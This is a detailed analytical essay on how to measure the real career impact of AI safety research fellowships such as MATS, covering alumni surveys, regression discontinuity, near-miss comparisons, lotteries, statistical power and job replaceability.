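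The commentary's argument is stronger if the answers are grouped. Résumés, connections and references make up 75 of the 126 mentions, or 60%. But one person could give several answers, so the 75 mentions might have come from only 30 people. Someone whose mentor recommended them probably also felt they had gained a connection and a better résumé. MATS would need to count how many people named at least one of the three, and how many named only skills.

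The gap between 32 and 30 is too small to show that skills matter more than credentials. Skills also came first and credentials second in 2024, so alumni valued both in each survey. The 32 are 26% of the 123 respondents, compared with 49% of the job-seekers in 2024. This doesn't mean the training got worse, because MATS may have put the question to only some of the 123, and the analysis may have counted blanks as "no", as it does for outcomes such as funding.

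The outcomes in the same analysis are less reliable than the reasons. Its frontier-lab column, already suspect for the summer 2025 cohort, also lists all four respondents from the Spring 2024 extension as being at frontier labs. MATS followed up with 18 people from that extension in December 2024 and found one who had joined a frontier lab, in a role outside safety. Some of the others could have joined one in the following months, but it would be surprising if all four respondents had.

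### What fellows would have done instead

Asking fellows about their plans at the start of a program avoids some of these problems, because they don't yet know how things will turn out. When Rocket and colleagues surveyed the Winter 2023–24 fellows, 24% chose alignment research without a mentor and 13% chose alignment research with one. According to their summary, fellows could give several answers, even though the instructions were to pick the category that best described their situation.

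Between 24% and 37% of fellows expected to be doing alignment research anyway, unless other categories on the form also included alignment research. The share was 37% if each fellow gave one answer, and 24% if fellows could give several and everyone who chose mentored research also chose unmentored research.

The format of the question seems to matter a great deal. In the previous cohort, from summer 2023, Rocket, Gil and colleagues found that 50% of fellows said they might have done independent research, 46% might have studied independently to build their skills, and 41% might have worked at a technology company. These add up to 137%, so many fellows gave more than one answer. The share who would have researched alone is unlikely to have halved in six months. The summer fellows probably ticked everything they might have done, while most of the winter fellows chose the most likely option.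 The summer category may also have included research unrelated to alignment.

Some fellows described what they would have done without the program. One from the summer cohort would have done an internship with the same mentor, but remotely and "in a much worse environment". Another would have been writing a PhD thesis in pure mathematics, and a third would have been supporting research that makes AI more capable. The program gave the first fellow better working conditions and the second a different research subject. It may have moved the third from capabilities work to safety work, at least for a summer.

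The 24% to 37% reflects fellows' plans for only one winter. Some of those who would have spent it at a technology company would presumably have moved into AI safety within a couple of years, even without MATS. Subtracting the 24% to 37% from the 75% of alumni who now work in the field gives a program effect of 38 to 51 percentage points, which is therefore probably too high.

The error could also go the other way. Of the eight winter fellows who would have done alignment research with a mentor, four were undergraduates and three were working toward a graduate degree. For these seven students, a winter of research might have been an internship before they returned to their courses, so they can't all be counted as people who would have stayed in the field.

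MATS has argued that most of its fellows would have ended up working in AI or machine learning anyway, since the median fellow was a master's or PhD student in a technical subject. It was responding to the worry that it draws people into AI who then make the technology more powerful. If MATS is right, its effect must come mainly from moving fellows into safety, getting them there sooner or making them better at it. The questions about a single summer or winter can't show how often it does any of these.

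### How much better was it, and for whom?

Neel Nanda reports that the median participant in the online phase of his stream rates that phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as good as what they would otherwise have done with the time. Only about eight of the 32 participants go on to the in-person program, so he probably did not choose the median participant for it, and gratitude for a place is unlikely to explain the rating.

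The gain is modest in terms of time. If participants worked full-time for all five weeks, a rating of 1.5 to 2.5 would mean they made as much progress as in 7.5 to 12.5 weeks of what they would otherwise have done, saving them 2.5 to 7.5 weeks. The first three weeks are part-time, so the actual saving is smaller. That is a good result for a phase that takes so little time, but it is far from evidence that the phase changed participants' careers.

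The training may have changed some people's plans in ways that a placement rate would miss. Jay Bailey, who later worked at the UK AI Security Institute, went through Nanda's training in the winter of 2022–23 but didn't get into the in-person phase. In a testimonial that Rocket and colleagues reprinted, he said it had helped him understand whether he wanted to pursue mechanistic interpretability long term. Someone who learns from a few weeks of training that another kind of safety work suits them better has benefited, even if they would be counted as a failure in a tally of interpretability jobs.

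In the summer of 2023, MATS also asked fellows how useful their summer would have been without the program. The question was optional, and 17 of the 60 answered it. Nine said "somewhat less" useful and eight said "much less", but fellows who regretted coming may have been the least willing to answer.

In a separate question, fellows rated how much they had strengthened their technical skills. The average was 7.2 on a scale from 1 (no improvement compared with what they would otherwise have done that summer) to 10 (significant improvement). The scale couldn't record a loss, so a fellow who would have learned more at a software company could only answer 1, the same as someone who would have learned exactly as much. If any fellows were in that position, the average overstates the benefit.

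When MATS asked alumni in 2024 whether the program had harmed any of the outcomes they reported, a former machine learning engineer said they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their job, where the technical problems were harder. Another said they would have spent more time learning to code without the program, but thought they would have lost about as much time to theoretical research later.

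Other alumni described different drawbacks. One had strained their relationship with a PhD supervisor by leaving to work on something unrelated to their thesis. Another thought writing a proposal and preparing a talk had taken a lot of time from their research. A third would have preferred to attend a year later, once they knew more machine learning, and worried that having already taken part would make it harder to return. One called the experience slightly negative overall because it made them feel they didn't belong in the AI safety community and slowed their involvement, though they didn't blame MATS alone.

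MATS says many alumni answered "no" to this question or praised the program, but it does not say how many, so the seven criticisms it published can't show how common harm was. They are still informative because several compare MATS with a specific alternative, which most of the praise does not.

One of the seven also reported that MATS had a large effect on them. Without it, they probably would not have gone into technical research at all. MATS could count this career as evidence of its effect on the field, even though the person was less than 70% confident that the change was for the better.

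### Coming without pay

Thomas-Walters argues that people willing to work unpaid would probably have entered the field anyway. This argument is based on about 22 alumni, the 30% who told MATS in 2024 they would have come without a stipend. In an earlier survey, Rocket and colleagues put the share at 35%.

The same answer also suggests that these alumni thought MATS was much better than their alternative, since working unpaid meant giving up whatever they could have earned elsewhere. If Ines could have joined the same interpretability team just as soon by working alone, she would have little reason to give up that income. So the people most willing to come for free might include those who gained most from the program.

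Thomas-Walters could be right that these alumni would have entered the field anyway, but they could still have gained a lot from the programs. Ines, for example, might be certain to enter eventually and still work unpaid to get there a year sooner. In that case the 30% would be evidence of both strong motivation and a real acceleration, and the dispute would be about how much later they would have entered without the programs.

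Willingness to work unpaid also depends on how much money someone has. When MATS followed up with some of the alumni who had named low amounts, these alumni mentioned savings, other funding and jobs they could return to. They also knew that MATS would still provide housing, food and an office. A talented fellow with rent to pay and a family to support might have needed the stipend, even if they were just as keen and just as likely to enter the field.

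Rocket and colleagues raise two further problems. Alumni answered knowing how valuable the program had been to them, which an applicant would not have known. The surveys also missed everyone who stayed away because the stipend was too low, and MATS had heard of one such person.

The behavior of people who came unpaid is better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question. In the winter of 2023–24, 15 people went through Nanda's online training without a stipend because MATS was short of money. That winter, 14 people joined as auditors, knowing that they could not continue to the in-person phase, and some or all of them may be among the 15. The auditors must therefore have valued the training or the people they met. But as far as MATS knows, none of them completed the two-week research sprint at the end, so there was a limit to what they would do for nothing.

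MATS could test Thomas-Walters's reading by asking the same fellows about pay and about their alternative plans. If those willing to come unpaid had mostly planned to do alignment research anyway, her case would be stronger. If they had mostly planned to take classes or work at technology companies, their answers about pay would more likely reflect how much they valued the program. The best time to ask would be at the application stage, before applicants know whether they got in. MATS could then check whether the most eager of the rejected applicants entered the field more often than the other rejected applicants.

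Even if she is right about all 22, they are less than a third of the respondents. The other 50 wanted at least some pay, and their answers don't show what they would have done without the program.

### Why people misjudge what would have happened

Fellows who say what they would have done without MATS are guessing, and they may underestimate other opportunities because they never needed to look for them. They may assume they would have stayed in the job or degree they had when they applied, but someone who wanted to work on interpretability would probably have kept looking for ways in, such as another fellowship, the next MATS cohort or a chance conversation at a conference.

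Researchers can test alumni's judgments of what a program changed when the program chooses some of its participants at random. In *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, David McKenzie (2018) studied a business plan competition in Nigeria that chose some winners at random and gave winners about $50,000 each on average. He asked winners how their businesses would have done without the prize, then compared their guesses with the results of similar entrants who did not win. The winners overestimated how much the prize had helped their firms survive and grow, and their guesses did not show which kinds of entrants had benefited most.

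A cash prize for a business is different from a research fellowship, so the size of the error in Nigeria is weak evidence of how large the error would be for MATS. But fellows, like the prize winners, know what happened to them and have to guess what would have happened otherwise. The result is a reason to expect alumni to overstate the program's effect on average, and to distrust comparisons between the effects reported by, for example, interpretability fellows and policy fellows.

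Memory can make the problem worse. Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984), in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, compared students who took a study skills course with others on its waiting list. Afterward, those who had taken the course remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, while those on the waiting list did not. The course did not improve students' grades, but they believed they had improved because they remembered starting out worse than they had.

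MATS avoided part of this problem in the winter of 2023–24 by asking fellows to rate themselves at the start and end of the program. Their average rating out of ten rose by 1.53 for technical skill and 1.35 for research taste. These figures don't depend on fellows accurately remembering their earlier ability, but they include whatever the fellows would have learned elsewhere in the same ten weeks. Some ratings fell, perhaps because those fellows had discovered how much they didn't know.

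Fellows also find it hard to estimate the effect of meetings with their research managers, which is easier to judge than the effect of a whole fellowship on a career. Rocket and colleagues asked them about the value of these meetings in two ways, which they describe as "functionally similar". The median fellow said the meetings had increased what they accomplished by 10%. The median estimate of extra productive hours was ten, which is only 2.5% of a program of ten 40-hour weeks. Better decisions could explain some of the gap, since they help people achieve more without working longer, but a fourfold difference suggests that many of the answers were little more than guesses.

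Alumni may also answer generously because MATS is asking. Many still rely on its network for references, collaborators and jobs, and some hope to return as mentors. Even an honest person who is unsure whether to tick "possibly" or "probably" might well choose the more favorable answer.

Asking fellows about facts would be more reliable than asking what they would have done without the program. On the day fellows accept a place, MATS could ask which other offers they have, which jobs and programs they have applied to, and whether they already know their mentor. It would then have a dated record that one fellow could have worked remotely with the same mentor, and that another, who had planned to return to a mathematics thesis, had no other route into the field at the time.

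## Comparing fellows with applicants who were turned away

A program could compare its fellows with similar applicants it rejected, instead of asking alumni what would have happened without it. Most of the fellowships could do this, because they reject far more people than they admit and still have the applications. None seems to have published such a comparison.

### What 17 programs had published

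Laura Thomas-Walters, a professional evaluator who was new to AI safety, audited 17 training programs in 2026. They included MATS, LASR Labs, PIBBSS, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program, as well as shorter courses and some policy fellowships. She used AI to find each program's published evidence, then checked every figure against the live page.

None of the 17 programs had published any comparison group. When they discussed what would have happened without the program, they relied on participants' own answers. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims, and only two published caveats next to their headline figure. None had said before a cohort began which outcomes it would measure, so a program could look at several afterward and publish the best one.

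Thomas-Walters estimates that at least $70 million has gone into such programs, and she found that the best-funded ones often shared the fewest details. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, has raised $35 million. It reports that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term or say how many graduates the figure covers. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only program to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Ryan Kidd replied that the camp probably did so because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs had less reason to.

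The audit prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good also said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort. Kidd said MATS was working on an updated impact analysis, but by early October 2026 there was no sign of it, or of a study of rejected applicants from any other program. The unsigned MATS analysis from May can't substitute for such a study, because its career data come from a voluntary survey of alumni.

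### The funder's private evaluations

Better evidence may exist but be unpublished. Kidd says the charitable funder Coefficient Giving has done several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact and never shared them publicly. He expects it did the same for its other large grantees. He also suggests that these evaluations might be better than independent ones, because judging AI safety work takes technical knowledge that few outside evaluators have.

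Other readers objected that a funder choosing between grants may reasonably back the best option available without measuring what would have happened to the fellows otherwise. Kidd did not say whether the funder's investigations included rejected applicants, so we know that the funder looked closely at MATS, but not that it measured the program's effect. Thomas-Walters asked for the investigations to be made public. If they contain a comparison group, even a short published summary would tell readers more about the program's effect than another alumni survey could.

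### How regression discontinuity works

Thomas-Walters recommends regression discontinuity, which can be used when an institution admits people by score. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. An applicant with 71 is probably about as good as one with 69, but only the first gets in. If people just above the line do much better afterward than people just below it, the program is the likely reason.

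A researcher would begin by collecting everyone's score and later outcome, for example whether they work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. She would then fit one line through the outcomes of the people below 70 and another through those of the people above it, and extend both lines to 70. The gap between them at that point is her estimate of the program effect. If S is the score and c the threshold, then

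E[Y₁ − Y₀ | S = c] = lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s].

The first term on the right is the average outcome as one approaches the threshold from above, and the second is the average as one approaches it from below.

Suppose the share of applicants with jobs in the field rises steadily from 35% at a score of 50 to 55% just below the admission threshold of 70. It then jumps to 75% at the threshold and rises at the same rate to 95% at a score of 90. If applicants are spread evenly over those scores, 85% of fellows have such jobs and 45% of rejected applicants do. The jump at the threshold shows that only 20 of those 40 points come from the program. The other 20 are the selection effect, because people with higher scores would have done better anyway.

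This comparison works only if applicants just above and just below the cutoff would have had similar prospects without the program. It would fail if staff rounded a 69 up to 70 for applicants they had heard good things about, since the people at 70 would then have an extra advantage. It would also fail if another funder gave grants to everyone who scored 70.

Even a perfect study of this kind measures the effect only for applicants near the threshold. In the example, the program turned away nobody with a score of 90, so fellows with that score have no rejected applicants to be compared with. The program might have made no difference to them or changed their whole careers. Thomas-Walters accepts this limit, but thinks the effect on marginal applicants is what a funder most needs to know when deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60. That effect is much less useful for deciding whether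 the program should exist.

### Why MATS is a poor fit

Thomas-Walters argues that all these programs have a ready-made comparison group because they score applicants numerically. But at MATS, mentors decide whom to take, and they don't share a scale. A MATS staff member has written that mentors' criteria vary a lot and that mentors rarely compete for the same top picks.

According to the unsigned MATS analysis, interpretability streams gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams favored software engineering and soft skills. An applicant who just missed a place in one stream might therefore be the first choice of another, so no single list would identify the marginal applicants.

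MATS did use a score at an earlier stage in summer 2026 to decide which applicants on the empirical track could apply to particular streams. A researcher could compare applicants above and below that cutoff, but passing it gave an applicant only a chance of a place. According to MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, applicants with the lowest scores at the final stage "essentially never get ranked" by a mentor.

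A minimum score at the 40th percentile of final-stage applicants would have excluded about a quarter of the people whom mentors ranked. Mentors ranked 33 of the 235 applicants (14%) in the lowest four tenths, compared with about 29% of those in the upper six tenths. The rates within the lowest four tenths were 19.0%, 6.8%, 30.4% and 1.6%. The analysis recommends a minimum at around the 30th to 40th percentile and says it would exclude nobody with a real chance, but these figures don't support such a strong statement.

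Some of the low scorers had reached the final stage by other routes, such as doing very well on a coding test or being recommended by a language model, which helps explain the uneven pattern. The analysis identifies 14 people who advanced in the regular way with the lowest scores, and mentors ranked none of them. But their average score was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, far below the average of 1.78 among people who failed that stage. They can't have been typical of applicants near the cutoff, and some of their scores may be errors.

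The line fell mostly in the second-highest fifth of all empirical applicants. MATS reports that 58% of that group reached the final stage and 8.4% were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 28.7% ranked in the top fifth. So roughly one in seven of those in the second-highest fifth who reached the final stage was ranked. About three quarters of ranked applicants on the empirical track received offers, so crossing the line raised a person's chance of an offer by perhaps ten percentage points.

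Researchers can still estimate an effect when a threshold changes the chance of admission without fully determining who gets in. They divide the jump in outcomes at the threshold by the jump in admissions. If MATS raises a marginal fellow's chance of working in the field by 20 percentage points, and crossing the threshold raises the chance of admission by ten points, the expected jump in outcomes is two points. Detecting that reliably would take more than 9,000 people on each side of the threshold, assuming about 40% of them would end up in the field anyway, but the whole empirical track had 1,683 applicants.

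The mentors' own lists are a better starting point. One could compare the last person offered a place in each stream with the next person on that stream's list, then average the differences across streams. Both people in each pair would have impressed the same mentor, which matters because mentors valued different things. The estimate would still be somewhat too high if mentors are any good at ranking, because the people they preferred would on average have done slightly better even without the program.

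### What happens to rejected applicants

People MATS turns away often apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, about 26%, had applied before. A comparison group of applicants rejected from an older cohort will therefore include some people who later became fellows.

Some rejected applicants get in on a later attempt. Removing them from the comparison group would be a mistake, because they are probably among the keenest and most able of those rejected. It is safer to keep everyone in the group the original decision put them in, but this makes the effect look smaller. Suppose MATS raises the chance of a job in the field from 55% to 75%, and one in five near-miss applicants gets in later. The comparison group's rate is then 59%, and the measured gap is 16 percentage points instead of 20.

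Some applicants whom MATS narrowly turns down will join LASR Labs, Astra or the Anthropic Fellows Program instead. Comparing MATS fellows with them would show how much better MATS is than an applicant's next option, which is useful to MATS and its funders. But the comparison could find almost no difference even if fellowships in general were very effective. A researcher would need to record which other programs each person attended, and pool applications from several programs to learn what happens to people who get into none of them.

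Finding out where rejected applicants work now should be easier than getting them to answer a survey, since many have public profiles. Thomas-Walters notes that programs would need applicants' consent to use their scores for this comparison, or at least a documented legal justification, because applicants supplied the information for a selection decision. She also recommends publishing the definitions and planned analysis beforehand, and not telling whoever classifies the jobs who was a fellow. Otherwise, someone hoping to show that the program works might count borderline cases as successes only for fellows.

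### How large a study would have to be

Even a good comparison could be too small to give a clear answer. Suppose a researcher finds 60 marginal fellows, 75% of whom work in the field, and 60 near-miss applicants, 55% of whom do. The standard error of the 20-point gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance from one such study to another, is

√(0.75 × 0.25/60 + 0.55 × 0.45/60) ≈ 0.085,

or 8.5 percentage points. By the usual convention, a study has enough people if it would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result when the effect is real. That requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 24 points. The chances for other effects, with 75% of fellows in the field each time, are as follows.

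| True difference | Chance of detecting it with 60 people on each side |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 9% |
| 10 points | 23% |
| 20 points | 65% |
| 30 points | 94% |

Such a study would probably detect a very large effect of MATS on marginal fellows, but it would usually miss a moderate one. If it found a gap of ten points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −6 to 26, so the program might have had no effect or might have brought one in four of these fellows into the field. A reader of the audit worried that people would mistake such a result for proof that the program doesn't work.

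The MATS figures for summer 2026 allow a slightly larger comparison. A study of all 126 people who got offers and all 63 on the waiting list could detect a gap of about 21 points or more with 80% power. But it would include the fellows whom mentors wanted most, so the selection effect would be larger. Detecting a ten-point gap would take about four cohorts of that size.

A full regression discontinuity study needs many more people because it has to estimate how outcomes change with the score as well as the jump at the threshold. If scores are spread evenly on each side, fitting a line on each side doubles the standard error. With 60 people a side, the standard error would be about 17 points, and the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 48 points. It would need 240 people on each side to match the precision of the simple comparison.

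Thomas-Walters recognizes that most of the programs are too small to do this alone. LASR Labs, for example, has 12 to 16 fellows in a cohort. She suggests pooling data across programs or, if that isn't possible, comparing admitted applicants with near misses. Pooling would give a more precise average, but the average might hide one excellent program and several that achieve little. The analysis would also have to account for programs' different scoring methods. One reader with long experience of technical hiring warned that even members of a single panel can mean different things by the same label without noticing, and that the panel's standards can drift between rounds.

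### The people who left Nanda's stream after the online phase

Neel Nanda's stream has a more promising comparison group for interpretability. In each round, about 24 people pass the same demanding application as his eight or so fellows, get the same training and complete a research sprint, but do not go on to the in-person program. Comparing the two groups would estimate the effect of the 12 weeks in person and any extension on people who had already done the online phase.

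Many of the 24 also received substantial help, as did their counterparts in the summer 2025 round. Five of those counterparts found other MATS mentors, and eight to ten wrote papers with Nanda's help. If that round also had about 24 such people and the two groups didn't overlap, up to 15 (63%) got part of what the study is meant to measure. If all five also wrote papers with Nanda's help, the share would still be at least a third.

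This makes the in-person program look less effective than it is. If the five who found other mentors went on to interpretability careers, the comparison would count them as people who succeeded without a fellowship, although they had one. Leaving out everyone who got help would make the program look more effective than it is, because Nanda presumably helped people with good sprint projects, and the remaining applicants would be weaker than the fellows.

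Nanda also chooses his eight after watching everyone's work, so he probably separates strong from weak candidates better than most admissions processes do. That makes the comparison less fair, because the 24 he turned away include people who were not close to getting in. The fairest comparison would be between the last few he admitted and the next few on his list. Taking four people from each side in each of eight rounds would give 32 fellows and 32 near misses, enough to detect a gap of about 33 percentage points.

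Some people who left more recent rounds probably found other mentors too, since MATS reports that streams ranked 13 of the 23 Nanda trainees in its main process for summer 2026.

Despite these problems, his stream is one of the few places where somebody could answer the question for interpretability in particular. He knows how each person did in the sprint, whom he helped afterward and, in many cases, where they work now. He could publish outcomes separately for the fellows, the people who found other mentors, those he helped with a paper, and everyone else. Even without a precise estimate, it would be informative if the people who got no further help entered the field almost as often as the fellows.

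### What near-miss studies have found elsewhere

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch grant for researchers who had recently finished a PhD. They compared applicants whose review scores fell just above the funding threshold with those just below it. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further research funding, a difference of about €180,000.

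The competition had a large effect on careers, but the study found no evidence that this was because the grant enabled winners to do better research. Winning one grant seemed to make it easier to win another, and people who narrowly missed out applied for later grants less often.

A MATS fellowship could work partly in the same way. Employers may see it as a sign of quality, and rejected applicants may give up, as a few people Lawrence Chan knows did. A near-miss study would then overstate how many people the program added to the field.

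A start-up accelerator provides support closer to that of a fellowship. In *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018) examined Start-Up Chile, which gave new companies about $40,000 in cash and shared office space, and offered some of them entrepreneurship training as well. Using thresholds at both stages of selection, they found no evidence that the cash and office space alone improved the companies' performance. Companies that also received the training did significantly better.

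This shows how a program can learn which of its parts matter. MATS could compare people who narrowly got an extension with those who narrowly did not, although its high acceptance rate for extensions leaves few near misses in each cohort. The result from Chile is a reason to take mentorship seriously as a cause of success, but companies and researchers differ too much for us to infer much about MATS from the size of the effect.

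### Counting before and after

BlueDot compared what participants in its 2022 alignment course were doing before and after the course. It judged from their applications that 18 of the 342 people it accepted, or 5%, were already working on AI safety. In 2024 it looked them up and surveyed them, and found that 123 were working on AI safety roughly full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

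The count shows that many people who took the course entered the field, but not how many did so because of it. They had applied because they were already interested in the subject, and the field was growing. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, later wrote that one can never know which steps people took because of a course if they were already interested.

BlueDot claims less than the rise from 5% to 37% suggests. Of the 105 additional people in the field, 85 had already said they wanted to work in it, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of them would not have entered the field without the course. At £440 per student, the course cost about £1,400 for each of the 105, or £7,500 for each of the 20.

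BlueDot also rejected 108 applicants. If the share of them working on AI safety had risen from 5% to 20% over the same two years, about half of the increase among participants would probably have happened without the course. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one group's change from the other's. It allows for the groups starting at different levels, but assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the course. That assumption is doubtful here, because BlueDot presumably rejected the applicants who seemed least likely to benefit.

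Arb Research (2024), a consultancy that AI Safety Camp hired, raised the same concern in its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. It estimated that the camp spent about $12,000 to $30,000 for each new AI safety researcher, but warned that the camp draws people who are already interested in the field, so those who seem to have made a sudden leap into it may not have needed the camp to do so. An outside evaluator has less reason to flatter the program, but still cannot measure its effect without a comparison group.

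### Could MATS admit some fellows by lottery?

Randomization would remove the selection effect, because chance alone would decide who got in. One reader of the audit, drawing on practice in global health, suggested that for one round MATS choose fellows at random from among its best applicants, then follow both those it accepted and those it turned away for several years.

Kidd objected that the field has only a few years before AI matches human abilities in every area, so every cohort matters. He said that a slightly weaker fellow could waste an excellent mentor's time, and that MATS could not force its volunteer mentors to work with fellows they had not chosen. MATS's most important results, such as new organizations, also usually appear 6 to 18 months after the program.

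Thomas-Walters replied that urgency is a reason to study past applicants. Studying them would not make any cohort worse or ask mentors to take people they did not choose. It also largely answers the objection about delay, because MATS turned away 366 applicants for the winter of 2023–24, nearly three years ago, and could look up their careers today.

Mentors' objection to a lottery is harder to answer if it covers the whole cohort, but they might accept a smaller one. A mentor could choose most of their fellows as usual, then name two candidates they would be equally happy to supervise and let chance decide which of them gets the last place. If 60 mentors agreed, the study would have 60 people in each group, with a standard error of about 8.5 points and no need to fit lines through scores. Mentors would lose little as long as they found the two candidates hard to separate, though some would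 surely refuse.

Readers also disagreed about fairness. One thought it would feel wrong for the best applicant to lose a place in a lottery at a critical point in their career. Another replied that the ranking among strong applicants is mostly noise, and that a program could announce the rules in advance and give those who lost a certificate saying they had qualified. The certificate might help them find other work, but it would also tell employers that MATS had approved of them, so the study would no longer measure the value of that approval.

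Kidd doubted the results would be worth the trouble, though he thought they could help people compare fellowships with other ways of spending money. The reader who proposed the trial thought MATS could also learn how it helps, for instance whether it gets fellows more jobs or better ones. As a faster alternative, Kidd suggested asking experts to judge the research that fellows produce by the end of the program. That could help MATS choose mentors and improve its training, but it would not measure the program effect unless the experts also judged what similar people had done elsewhere in the same months.

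### When a few fellows matter most

Near-miss studies would leave out a program's best few participants, which is a problem if, as the ML4Good reader argued, the program exists mainly for them. When another reader raised a similar concern, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are the most likely to enter the field on their own.

Her reply is plausible if the outcome is having a job in the field, but less convincing if it is the value of someone's research or whether they start an organization. Marius Hobbhahn might well have worked in AI safety without MATS, but he says Apollo would not have existed.

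Randomizing a whole cohort would include exceptional people, but it might still fail to measure the program's effect on them. Thomas-Walters was answering a reader who imagined one person in a cohort of 60 contributing about half of its impact. In that case, the result of a trial with 60 people in each group would depend mainly on which group that person was assigned to. A program that wants credit for its exceptional fellows will need evidence about each of them, such as what other offers they had when they accepted and when they first met their co-founders.

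## Whether the job would have been filled anyway, and how programs share credit

A near-miss study could show that a program moved people into interpretability without showing that the field gained any researchers. Suppose Ines joins a company's interpretability team only because of her fellowship. If the team would otherwise have hired someone just as good, the program hasn't made the team larger or better. Replaceability is the degree to which an equally good person would have filled the job.

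Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field grow only if the fellow would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have taken the job. None of the 17 programs she audited had published anything about the second condition. The closest evidence she found came from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 headhunting placements in which the employer hired someone it was not otherwise considering.

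### How replaceability changes the numbers

In one of the invented examples above, 75 of every 100 fellows had jobs in the field, and 45 would have had them without the program. The program therefore moved 30 people into the field, or 40% of those it placed. If each of those 30 jobs had a 30% chance of staying empty without the program, the program added nine researchers on average, or 0.12 per placement (0.4 × 0.3).

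The 30% is as invented as the rest, and the right figure depends on what stops employers from hiring more people.

| What limits hiring | Chance the job would have stayed empty | Researchers added per 100 fellows | Stipend and compute per added researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly candidates | 80% | 24 | $180,000 |
| A mixture | 30% | 9 | $480,000 |
| Mostly funding or supervisors | 5% | 1.5 | $2,880,000 |

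When a team has money and supervisors but can't find anyone good enough, one more good candidate usually means one more researcher. A team that can pay for three people and has ten good applicants will hire three whether or not a particular fellow applies. The same is true if the team has plenty of money but its only senior researcher can supervise just three juniors.

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes they are unrelated, which is doubtful. The most able fellows are probably the hardest to replace and the most likely to have found such a job without the program. Suppose half of the 75 placed fellows are experienced, each with a 20% chance of having needed the program and a 50% chance that their job would otherwise have stayed empty. For the other half, the chances are 60% and 10%. The averages are still 40% and 30%, but the program adds six researchers instead of nine.

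Other complications favor the program. The second-choice candidate whom Ines displaces might take a job elsewhere that would have stayed empty. If that happens 20% of the time, the program adds about 13 researchers instead of nine. The second choice may also be somewhat weaker than Ines, in which case the field gains the difference. Founders also create jobs. The people who started Apollo did not take their posts from anyone, although their funders might otherwise have given the money to another group.

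### What limits hiring in interpretability

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) reviews about three years of public writing on hiring in the field and concludes that the field has strong pipelines for young researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, even though many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Her projection is four to five times MATS's estimate of the number of technical researchers in the field in the winter of 2023–24.

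The field has grown since then, and some of the graduates will be doing a second fellowship. Żurek also based part of her account on her own unpublished research, and she warns that she had been in the field only four months. But even if her estimate is twice the true number, the supply of junior researchers is very large. She does not say how many work on interpretability. If a fifth did, that would be 400 to 500 people in one year. By comparison, Nanda's stream had seven alumni doing interpretability at frontier labs after three years.

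The best direct evidence comes from employers. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. He found that a shortage of senior people who could supervise others was a major limit on hiring, even where there was money to hire. Some larger organizations had the capacity to take more people but could not get approval for the posts. MATS chose the organizations and Teichman summarized their impressions, so the interviews can't show how common each problem was. Still, MATS trains mostly junior researchers, so it has little reason to exaggerate how hard they are to absorb.

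Żurek relies heavily on Teichman's report, so the two are not independent. She also cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, similarly says that money is available but too few people can decide where it should go. A small interpretability group might therefore be unable to hire because nobody has had time to assess its grant application, which for Ines has the same result as a lack of money.

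A shortage of grantmakers and mentors also raises the question of whether the next able person should go into research. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, argues that many of the marginal hires at places such as Apollo, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams would have more impact by starting or joining organizations that bring people into the field. The author's team funds such organizations and may be biased towards them. If the argument is right, a placement at a famous employer could be a worse outcome than it looks, even when nobody else would have filled the job.

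Employers struggle to find people although thousands of fellows graduate, and some fellowships leave places empty. A team with few supervisors can hire only people who need little supervision, and those people are rare. Teichman's interviewees wanted researchers who could work on their own almost immediately. So an unusually independent fellow may be very hard to replace, while a typical fellow competes with many others who are about as good.

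This suggests that programs can also help when supervisors are scarce, by training fellows to need less supervision. A senior researcher with eight hours a week for supervision could take on four juniors at two hours each. If a fellowship trained two of them to need only one hour each, the researcher would have time for a fifth. The program would then have made room for another researcher, even if both fellows would have got their jobs without it. Some fellows, such as Bloom and Conmy, also become supervisors by mentoring others.

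None of this evidence separates interpretability from other technical work. In 2025 and 2026, most junior interpretability fellows were probably fairly replaceable, and a few probably were not. The market may have been different in 2023, when Conmy joined Google DeepMind, so this estimate may not hold for every cohort.

### What employers gain from screening

Thomas-Walters accepted that screening can help employers even if it changes nobody's career, and Teichman's interviews suggest why. His interviewees put far more trust in a recommendation from a respected colleague who had worked with the candidate than in job interviews, credentials or publications. Fellowships produce such recommendations, and sometimes the mentor is also the employer.

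The time this saves is especially valuable when senior researchers are scarce, because they also do much of the hiring. If filling a post normally takes 60 hours of their time, and hiring a fellow with a trusted reference takes 20, the team saves 40 hours, enough for two hours of supervision a week for 20 weeks.

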